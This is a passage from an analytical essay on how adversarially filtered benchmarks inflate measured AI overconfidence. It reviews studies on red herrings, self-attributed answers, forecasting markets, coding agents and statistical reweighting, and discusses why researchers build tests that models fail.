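Reasoning didn't clearly protect the models from the red herring. Accuracy fell by 11 points in models that reasoned by default and by 14 in those with no reasoning mode, a difference that chance could explain. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the red herring still lowered it by as much as before.

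The red herring caused the fall from 59% to 46% by changing the models' answers. A filter with a retention ratio of about 0.6 would produce the same fall by discarding some of the right answers, without changing any. Akimitsu kept every problem whether or not the models solved it, and used each one in both versions. Like random assignment, this makes the two groups of problems equally hard apart from the trap. An unusually obscure problem or a wrong answer key affected both versions. The 12 points therefore measure how much the trap misled the models, with no contribution from selection by failure.

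Before measuring accuracy, Akimitsu had each model rate the difficulty of the clean problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The red herrings lowered accuracy most on the problems the models had rated easiest.

| Model's difficulty rating | Correct, clean version | Correct, with red herring | Change in points | Never solved in clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% | −18 | 14% |
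| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% | −14 | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% | −10 | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% | −6 | 42% |

Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the relationship between rated difficulty and damage was half as strong.

*MultiZebraLogic* (2025), by contrast, found the largest drop in accuracy on hard problems. It adds irrelevant clues to logic puzzles. Five of them lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3 points on average, but by about 15 points on large puzzles and very little on small ones, which were easy for o3-mini. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because puzzle size is an objective measure of difficulty, whereas a model's rating of difficulty may be wrong.

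*Wrong and More Confident* bases the claim in its title on how difficult models rated the problems, not on their stated confidence. Models rated the problems with red herrings as easier than the clean ones by 0.18 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The ratings also predicted success poorly. They do suggest that the models failed to notice the trap, since they would otherwise have rated those problems as harder. A model that was calibrated on the clean problems and kept the same confidence on the others would be overconfident on those by 12 percentage points.

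*Reasoning Shift* (2026) took a model's partly finished reasoning and asked the model how confident it was, showing it either the problem alone or the problem with extra text around it. Average confidence was higher with the extra text. This is a failure of self-assessment, because the reasoning being judged was the same in both cases.

A red herring can still resemble the trick questions that Gigerenzer and colleagues described. If nearly everything in an exam problem is relevant, using all the information is a good strategy, and a model that follows it could be calibrated on ordinary exams. The experiment shows what happens when this strategy fails, but not how often it fails in normal use. Contracts and medical records contain plenty of irrelevant detail, so a model that tries to use all of it could be overconfident even on a random sample of questions about them.

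### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A final set of experiments keeps the question and answer fixed and varies whether the answer is presented as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models with freely available weights on four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers presented each option as the answer twice, once as if the model had given it and once as part of the user's message, and each time asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

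The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they offered a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, should have made them more confident in the user's answers instead.

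The choice of questions can't explain this bias, because both conditions used the same questions and answers. The size of the bias may still vary between tests. With percentages, it averaged 8 points on TruthfulQA and 10 on GSM8K's simple maths problems.

We can check which condition is closer to the truth because exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for those presented as the user's. Confidence was too high in both conditions, but much more so for answers presented as the model's own.

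These numbers can't simply be subtracted from an ordinary overconfidence score, because the researchers attributed every option to the model, including ones it would never have chosen, and three-quarters of the options were wrong. The bias could be smaller for answers a model picks itself, especially if the model is already almost certain. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a related bias in models' real choices. When a model could see its first answer, it became more confident in that answer and less likely to change it, despite receiving no new information to support it.

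The same bias may have raised one of the scores in the study by Michael and colleagues. For HaluEval, they supplied the answers, about half of them false, but told the model in the prompt that the answers were its own. Models were overconfident by 17 points on this set, and Claude Sonnet 4 by 44. Repeating the test with the answers attributed to a user would show how much of that overconfidence came from the prompt.

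## AI confidence on questions not chosen for model failure

Red herrings and relabelled answers show that models can be overconfident for reasons other than selection. To find out how overconfident models usually are, researchers need questions chosen without regard to whether models get them wrong. On LifeEval, one such set, models averaged +7. Forecasting questions also qualify, because the people who write them don't yet know the answers and so can't favour the ones that models get wrong.

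### KalshiBench

Kalshi is a US exchange where people bet on whether events will happen. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) drew 300 Kalshi questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. On this test, KalshiBench, each model answered yes or no and gave a confidence level.

| Model | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Calibration error |
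|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 28.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 29.7 |

All five models were overconfident, but for four of them the calibration error is about two to three times the overconfidence score. Much of the difference probably comes from models giving their confidence in their own answer, when the prompt asked for their confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 95% sure of "no" should have written 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it must almost always have given its confidence in its own answer. An answer of "no, 95%" was then scored as a 95% forecast of "yes". Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so it mostly followed the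 instruction, and it had by far the lowest calibration error.

This problem has little effect on the overconfidence scores, because Nel's average confidence counts both 5 and 95 as 95% confidence. Counted the same way, about 28% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were wrong, whereas the calibration table suggests about two-thirds. GPT-5.2's calibration error would then be around 15 points instead of 39.5.

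Across the five models, between 15% and 32% of answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong. This is good evidence of overconfidence because it groups answers by confidence. Nel also reports mean confidence on wrong answers, which is weak evidence of overconfidence by itself. It was 69% to 80%, only 1 to 5 points below the models' overall confidence, so the models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

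Nel's other main result is that only Claude did better than forecasting the base rate every time. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Since 40% of these questions ended in "yes", forecasting 40% every time would score .24. Claude scored .227, and the others scored between .339 and .433.

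The misunderstanding affects these scores too. If GPT-5.2 answers "no, 95%" and the event doesn't happen, its squared error should be .0025, but it is scored as .90. A rough recalculation from its error rates at different confidence levels gives a Brier score near .25, about the same as forecasting the base rate. So the evidence that most models do much worse than that is weak.

### How prediction markets select questions

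Market questions are still a selected set. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that Polymarket, a similar exchange, filters out ambiguous questions and ones with obvious answers. For KalshiBench, Nel also kept at most two questions from any recurring series. Sports made up 28% of the sample and politics 18%, and all the questions closed within 46 days.

Choosing uncertain events makes a test harder but, unlike choosing questions a model got wrong, doesn't make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Events from a short period can still be unrepresentative, for example if unusually many favourites lose.

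### Larger forecasting tests

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 that Polymarket had settled, about half from before 2025 and half from the end of June 2025 onward. They asked six models only for a probability, which avoids the confusion in KalshiBench. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between .183 and .192, against about .216 for the base rate. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters roughly matched the base rate, and a smaller one did worse.

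The researchers didn't report overconfidence scores, but they did report the average squared gap between Claude Opus's forecasts and the observed frequencies. It was .012 on the later questions, or a typical gap of about 11 percentage points, which doesn't show whether Opus was overconfident or underconfident. Some of the later questions were not new to every model. About 480 of the 1,150 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered had closed before its training data ended, although the overlap was small for Opus.

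Models can be better calibrated when they have more information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models news reports and current market prices for 1,367 Kalshi events. The five models the paper highlighted had calibration errors of 4 to 7 points, compared with 7 for the market.

These errors aren't comparable with KalshiBench's, partly because the models could copy the market's prices. Events also contained 53 yes-or-no questions on average, such as whether each team in a league would win the championship. Only one team can win, so a model can be nearly right on most of these questions by giving every team a low probability. The researchers also chose events partly for their popularity, and 76% were about sports.

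*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) used all 104 matches of the tournament instead of choosing among them. About a day before each match, four AI assistants searched the web and estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The outcome each assistant rated most likely happened in 65% to 68% of matches, more often than the assistants had predicted. Calibration errors ranged from 7 to 12 points. If these errors were entirely due to underconfidence, as the calibration curves suggest, the overconfidence scores were between −7 and −12.

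However, this was only one tournament, and the assistants all favoured the same outcome in 92% of the matches, so their results are hardly independent. The betting market was underconfident too, since teams it gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. Favourites did unusually well, which would have made any sensible forecaster look underconfident.

### Forecasts of scientific results

Questions can be misleading even if nobody has used models' answers to filter them. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial overconfidence on questions written about 4,760 scientific advances. Six models answered about 45% to 53% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

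One pair of questions suggests a reason. The first was whether researchers would show that a particular type of opioid drug improves pain relief in mice without certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because the claim was so narrow, then answered yes to an altered, less specific version. Both answers were wrong. Detailed predictions usually come true less often than vague ones, but here the detailed claim came from a published result, so its narrowness was a misleading clue, like the football clue in a slanted quiz. One pair can't show how often this happened across the test.

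### Coding agents predicting their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports much larger gaps. Three models attempted 100 software tasks, and separate copies of the same models estimated the chance of success at different stages. The last three columns show overconfidence scores.

| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
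|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

When they reviewed the finished work, the models predicted success on 73%, 77% and 61% of tasks respectively. Telling them to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence in all three. A model could become less overconfident by lowering every estimate by the same amount, which helps whenever its estimates are too high. It could also lower its estimates more for failed attempts, which would mean it had become better at telling good work from bad.

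GPT lowered its estimates by about 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it became less confident but no better at telling the two apart. The researchers could calibrate its original estimates better just by rescaling them. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude by 8 and 16.

Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than chance. Looking for bugs raised it from 51% to 57% for Gemini and from 55% to 64% for Claude. Both models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, but with only 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

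The researchers drew the 100 tasks at random, but from SWE-bench Pro, where tasks require changing 107 lines of code on average and leading models typically solve between 23% and 44% of them. The researchers don't say whether the benchmark's makers also used model failures to choose tasks. If they did, this selection would have had to be strong to explain the results. If GPT had been calibrated and had given every task a 73% chance of success, it would take a retention ratio of about 0.2 to lower its success rate to 35%. For Gemini's estimates after the attempt, the ratio would have to be about 0.08.

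### Ordinary benchmarks

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five widely used question sets. The models were well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and got more than 90% right on both. They were poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, where they got less than 40% right.

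Accuracy explains the pattern better than the researchers' suggestion that models are calibrated when they retrieve knowledge and overconfident when a task demands expertise. SimpleQA doesn't fit that suggestion, because it tests recall of short facts. A model that gets 92% of a test right can't be overconfident by more than 8 points, even if it claims complete certainty every time. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy can hide overconfidence. They also found that calibration error rose as accuracy fell, with an almost perfect correlation for three of the four models, as would happen if the models always stated the same high confidence.

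Like SimpleQA, ARC-Challenge was filtered, even though it is one of the sets with good calibration. It contains questions that two simple programs had answered wrongly in 2018. That filter matters little now because modern models rarely make the same mistakes as those programs.

### Conjectures that a model chose for itself

A model can also select questions by its own confidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and solved nine (10.3%), so its overconfidence score was +51.

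Most of that score follows from the design. Every estimate had to be at least 50% and only 10% of the problems were solved, so the score had to be at least about +40. The model could have avoided this only by choosing more suitable problems or by saying it couldn't find 100. Choosing problems it rated highly also favours those it had overrated by chance, just as keeping the highest of 32 scores did in the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues.

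The estimates still helped to rank the problems. The model solved about 5% of the problems it rated below 70%, 18% of those it rated in the 70s and three of the eight it rated in the 80s. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time.

### Comparison with filtered tests

The table puts these signed scores next to two from tests that used model errors to choose questions.

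| Test | Source of the questions | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup | Every match | 65–68% | about −7 to −12 |
| LifeEval | Life tables | 53% | +7 |
| KalshiBench | Random market questions | 64–69% | +4.5 to +16 |
| Coding agents, after the attempt | Random tasks from a hard test | 22–35% | +34 to +55 |
| Open conjectures | The model's own choice | 10% | +51 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | Filtered by model errors | 36% | +42 |
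| Humanity's Last Exam, o1 to o3 | Filtered by model errors | 8–20% | +35 to +85 |

Overconfidence is much smaller on the first three tests than on the filtered ones, but those three are also much easier. When accuracy is similar, overconfidence can be similar too. GPT-5.2 Codex completed 35% of its coding tasks and was overconfident by 39 points, while GPT-4o answered 36% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and was overconfident by 42. The coding result shows that a model can be very overconfident even on a random sample from a hard test. Because the tasks and models differ, the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from SimpleQA's filter.

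The models also come from different years, so it helps to compare one model across tests. GPT-5.2 took both KalshiBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Its overconfidence score on KalshiBench was +15, and its calibration error on the exam was 45 points. Part of the difference comes from accuracy, because if GPT-5.2 had always reported 100% confidence, it would have been overconfident by 35 points on KalshiBench and 67 on the exam. It reached about two-fifths of that maximum on KalshiBench and two-thirds on the exam. GPT-5.2 was therefore still worse on the filtered test after accounting for accuracy, although the exam also differs in subject and format.

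How researchers ask for confidence can matter as much as which questions they use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states and the way it behaves are not interchangeable measures of confidence. Stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked. On the same coding tasks, Claude's overconfidence score was +37 before the attempt, −10 three-quarters of the way through and +34 afterwards.

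None of these tests uses a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots. Such a sample would be a better guide to everyday use, but researchers would need reliable answers, and many requests for advice or writing have no single correct answer.

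## Correcting for selection, and the case for adversarial tests

If the test-makers kept a log of the questions they rejected, researchers can use a simple calculation to find out how a model would have done without the test's filter. Otherwise, they have to collect new data.

### Restoring the missing right answers

In the 1,000-question example, the test-maker kept every wrong answer but only a random tenth of the right ones ($k$ = 0.1), so each remaining right answer represents ten from the original set. To undo the filter, the researcher counts each right answer $1/k$ = 10 times and each wrong answer once.

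| Stated confidence | Right answers kept | Counted as | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 450 | 50 | 47% | 90% |
| 60% | 30 | 300 | 200 | 13% | 60% |
| All | 75 | 750 | 250 | 23% | 75% |

Weighting mean confidence the same way also returns it to 75%, so the overconfidence score falls from +46 to zero. If the answerer had been overconfident on the full set, the weighted score would be positive.

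Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) applied it to medical prediction models, including in simulations where patients with one outcome were half as likely as the others to enter the data. The researchers knew those chances because they had set them. A test-maker's log can provide the same kind of information about questions.

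The weights also work for models that weren't used for filtering. If the test-maker filtered with model A, the researcher gives a weight of ten to every question that A got right, regardless of how model B answers it. B's weighted results then estimate how B would have done on the full set, and the researcher doesn't need to know B's retention ratio.

If the rejected questions still exist, it is simpler to ask those too. Pan and Pan (2026) recommend this in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* for a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's answer changes correctly when researchers edit the problem. Some researchers analyse only the problems the model originally solved. On arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 passed the check 58.1% of the time when it had solved the original problem, but 50.7% overall.

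### What weighting costs

Weighting corrects for the missing answers, but it leaves the accuracy estimate less precise. The standard error is about 1.4 points with all 1,000 questions and 2.5 points with the 325 that remain. Most of the increase comes from having fewer questions, since a random sample of about 310 would be equally precise.

The standard error grows quickly as $k$ falls. If the test-maker had kept only one right answer in a hundred, seven or eight answers would represent all 750, and the standard error would be about 7 points. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) makes the general point that weights can remove bias but add variance.

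When $k$ is zero, no right answers remain to be weighted. The finished test would look the same whether its 250 wrong answers came from a pool of 300 questions or 30,000. Reweighting can also fail when $k$ is above zero for each model. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discarded every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly. Some of GPT-4o's right answers survived because Claude got those questions wrong, but they can't represent the questions that both models got right.

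Test-makers can avoid this problem by giving every question some chance of inclusion. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Active Testing* so that they could check fewer answers. They favoured examples that a model would probably get wrong, recorded the chance of choosing each one, and used those chances to weight the results. If the chances are chosen well, the estimate is more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. Test-makers can therefore concentrate on hard questions and still estimate how a model would do on the whole pool.

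Even a few published counts can put bounds on the retention ratio. *ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions about architecture and tried them on four models. The 1,013 questions that at most half of the models got right became the main pool for human review, and the models' average accuracy on this pool was 36%. At least three models got each of the other questions right, so the average accuracy on all 2,200 was between 57% and 71%. The retention ratio was therefore between about 0.24 and 0.43 before the reviewers made their own choices.

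### Weights that miss part of the selection

Weights work only if they account for everything that affected the selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated patients whose chance of having a diagnostic test depended on two factors. Weighting by one factor made no difference to a model's predictions, but weighting by both improved them substantially. Pan and Pan also tried to correct the results from solved problems, weighting them by the number of steps that could be edited, but this removed only 23% to 34% of the gap.

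Noisy measurements also make corrections too small. Image-recognition models were 11.7 percentage points less accurate on a rebuilt version of ImageNet, a standard test, than on the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes 8.1 of those points to a difference in how the two sets of images were selected, measured by how often people agreed that an image matched its label. A correction that ignored the noise in those judgments would have been too small. Someone who uses rough difficulty ratings to reconstruct how questions were filtered will probably undercorrect for the same reason.

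### Collecting new data when there is no log

Researchers can ask the test's writers for more questions on the same subjects and keep them all, whatever the models answer. If a model is less overconfident on the new questions, the filter probably caused the difference. Any overconfidence that remains could come from the model or from the writers' choice of questions, since they may favour surprising facts without meaning to.

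Another option is to test models unrelated to the one used to filter the questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and discarded the questions it usually got right. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku was right 20% of the time from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 was still right 52% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%.

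But the filter removed many questions that were easy for GPT-5.6 as well as Haiku. GPT-5.6 correctly answered 79% of a sample of the discarded questions, again without seeing them. Models that guessed more like Haiku tended to lose more accuracy, though the link was only moderate after Ovcharov excluded one model that almost always chose the first option.

If an unrelated model of similar ability is much less overconfident than the filter model, part of the filter model's score probably comes from the selection. If the two are equally overconfident, they may share misconceptions or a general bias. The models need to be of similar ability because a difference in ability can also affect the scores. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the families used for filtering with three from other families. It attributed the large difference between the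 groups to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group, not to the filter.

Asking the filter model the same questions again shows how many of its errors were due to chance. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. One model repeated four of its nine errors every time, and the other repeated two of its eight. If those proportions held on a larger test, asking again would remove much of the gap that selection had created.

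Researchers can also keep the questions fixed and change something else, such as whether an answer appears to be the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence improved calibration by up to 26%. A remedy for overconfidence should also work on unfiltered questions, where just stating lower confidence is less likely to help.

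### People and models on the same questions

If people were as overconfident as models on a filtered test, its questions might be misleading for everyone. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on 243 quiz questions. Each question is a series of clues that get easier, and a team can buzz in to answer as soon as it is confident enough. Seventeen teams of trivia players and three models played 93 matches. Fifteen players also gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz.

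For most of each question, most of the people were less accurate than the best models, but they were better at deciding when to buzz. On most questions, people with a correct guess buzzed more than half the time, while models with a correct guess buzzed less than 45% of the time. Models were typically more likely than people to buzz with a wrong guess. Players described GPT-4 as too aggressive. When the clues described a trip Alice Walker made to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while the human players correctly named Walker.

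The models' lower accuracy can't explain this difference, but the choice of questions might. The writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. They had to keep its guess wrong until near the end, and the researchers encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. The questions had to stay clear for people, so they were more likely to mislead models than people. On questions chosen another way, people might do no better than models.

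The buzzing rule may have put the models at a further disadvantage. Sung and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold using ordinary quiz questions, so the threshold wasn't adjusted for tricky clues. The human teams, however, could become more cautious as they played.

A fairer comparison would include questions designed to be hard for people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions designed so that people would often be wrong and feel unsure. People got 47% right but were 64% confident, an overconfidence score of +17. Giving both sets of questions to people and models would show whether each group looks worse on the questions designed to be hard for it.

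### Selection while a model is in use

Selection can also happen after a model has answered. Many AI systems generate several candidate answers to a problem, score them, and show the user the highest-scoring one. Zhuang and colleagues found that in all 126 of their runs, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, the chosen answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model, even though the researchers had first calibrated the scores on single answers.

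Selecting the best of several answers can make a safety rule fail. The researchers set confidence thresholds so that at most 5% of the single answers above them would be wrong. When they applied these thresholds to the best of 16 answers, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. When they set the thresholds using selected answers instead, the error rate never exceeded 5%.

They could also correct the confidence itself by accounting for the number of candidates and their average score. Across 184 settings, which included other kinds of selection, the gaps ranged from −12 to +21 points before this correction and from −3 to +2 after it. On unfamiliar datasets, up to 6 points of overconfidence remained.

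When a system picks the highest-scoring answer, the arithmetic resembles that of a filtered test. But users see the answer the system picks, and its confidence really is too high. Overconfidence that comes only from a test-maker's filter doesn't affect users, because their questions don't go through that filter.

### Why researchers build tests that models fail

Easy tests stop being useful as models improve. When leading models did too well on 599 candidate tasks for *APEX-Accounting* (2026), its makers kept only the hardest groups of tasks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

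Rare errors are also hard to find by random sampling. If a model states a dangerous mistake with near certainty in one of every 1,000 answers on average, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none. A test-maker who looks for such mistakes can find many more and study what they have in common.

Users may be especially vulnerable to these errors because they often ask questions they can't answer themselves. Sung and colleagues therefore designed a score that penalises confident errors more when fewer people know the answer.

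Attackers choose their inputs too, so a model's average performance on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people without special expertise wrote examples meant to fool a model but not another person, and were very good at it. Models trained on these examples also did better on existing tests.

### What adversarial tests get wrong

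Bowman and Dahl agreed that standard tests had become too easy but argued that collecting questions a model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. This method can remove whole skills from a test because the model used to select the questions already has them. A new model can also score well without being better, just by making different errors from that model. Bowman and Dahl suggested using ordinary tests for regular evaluation and holding occasional competitions to see how hard it is to fool each model.

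Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on which model was used to filter the questions. On one test, the strongest filters left the scores so close together that a few answers could change the ranking. Phang and colleagues still considered adversarial tests viable, but advised researchers to evaluate many models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the filter model's score, which usually drops the most.

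Researchers still filter test questions, and doing so still causes problems. Ovcharov's results show that a filter based on one model may not work for a stronger one, and he suspects that repeated filtering will remove the questions that best distinguish between models. *ARCH-B* warns that questions every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid, so people need to check them.

These objections matter less when the aim is to find failures. A well-checked adversarial test can reveal confident errors and what triggers them. To learn how common these errors are, or how overconfident a model is in general, researchers also need a random sample or a log that lets them correct for how the questions were filtered.

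### Should confidence allow for a tricky test?

An answerer who knows a test's retention ratio should lower its confidence to match. A warning that the questions are tricky is less helpful, because the answerer still has to guess how far to lower its confidence.

A model with no warning faces a harder problem. Suppose half the questions on which it would say 90% come from ordinary use and half from a test with a ratio of 0.1, and it can't tell them apart. It will be right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 47% of the test questions. If it says 69% on all of them, it is calibrated over the mixture but underconfident on the ordinary questions and overconfident on the test questions, by about 21 points each. If it says 90%, it is calibrated for ordinary users but looks badly overconfident on the test. It would be unfair to call that overconfidence a fault unless the questions themselves gave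 the model some reason for doubt.

Sometimes a question contains clues about how confident a model should be. For example, the LifeEval questions of Michael and colleagues state a margin, and a model whose confidence doesn't change with that margin isn't using information in the question. The style of a question can also be a clue. A model trained on many quizzes could have learned that a question about cracking one's knuckles often has a surprising answer.

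Changing a prompt can lower a model's confidence without improving its judgment. When Xu and colleagues asked only for an estimated score, some models became underconfident on easy questions. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), models asked to reconsider changed correct answers so often that their accuracy fell. A general warning about tricky questions might have similar effects, but neither experiment tested such a warning.

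Researchers could test whether models adjust correctly to such a warning by including the retention ratio in the prompt. A calibrated model that would otherwise give 90% confidence should give 82% when the stated ratio is 0.5 and 47% when it is 0.1. A model that lowered its confidence without using the ratio would lower it by about the same amount both times.
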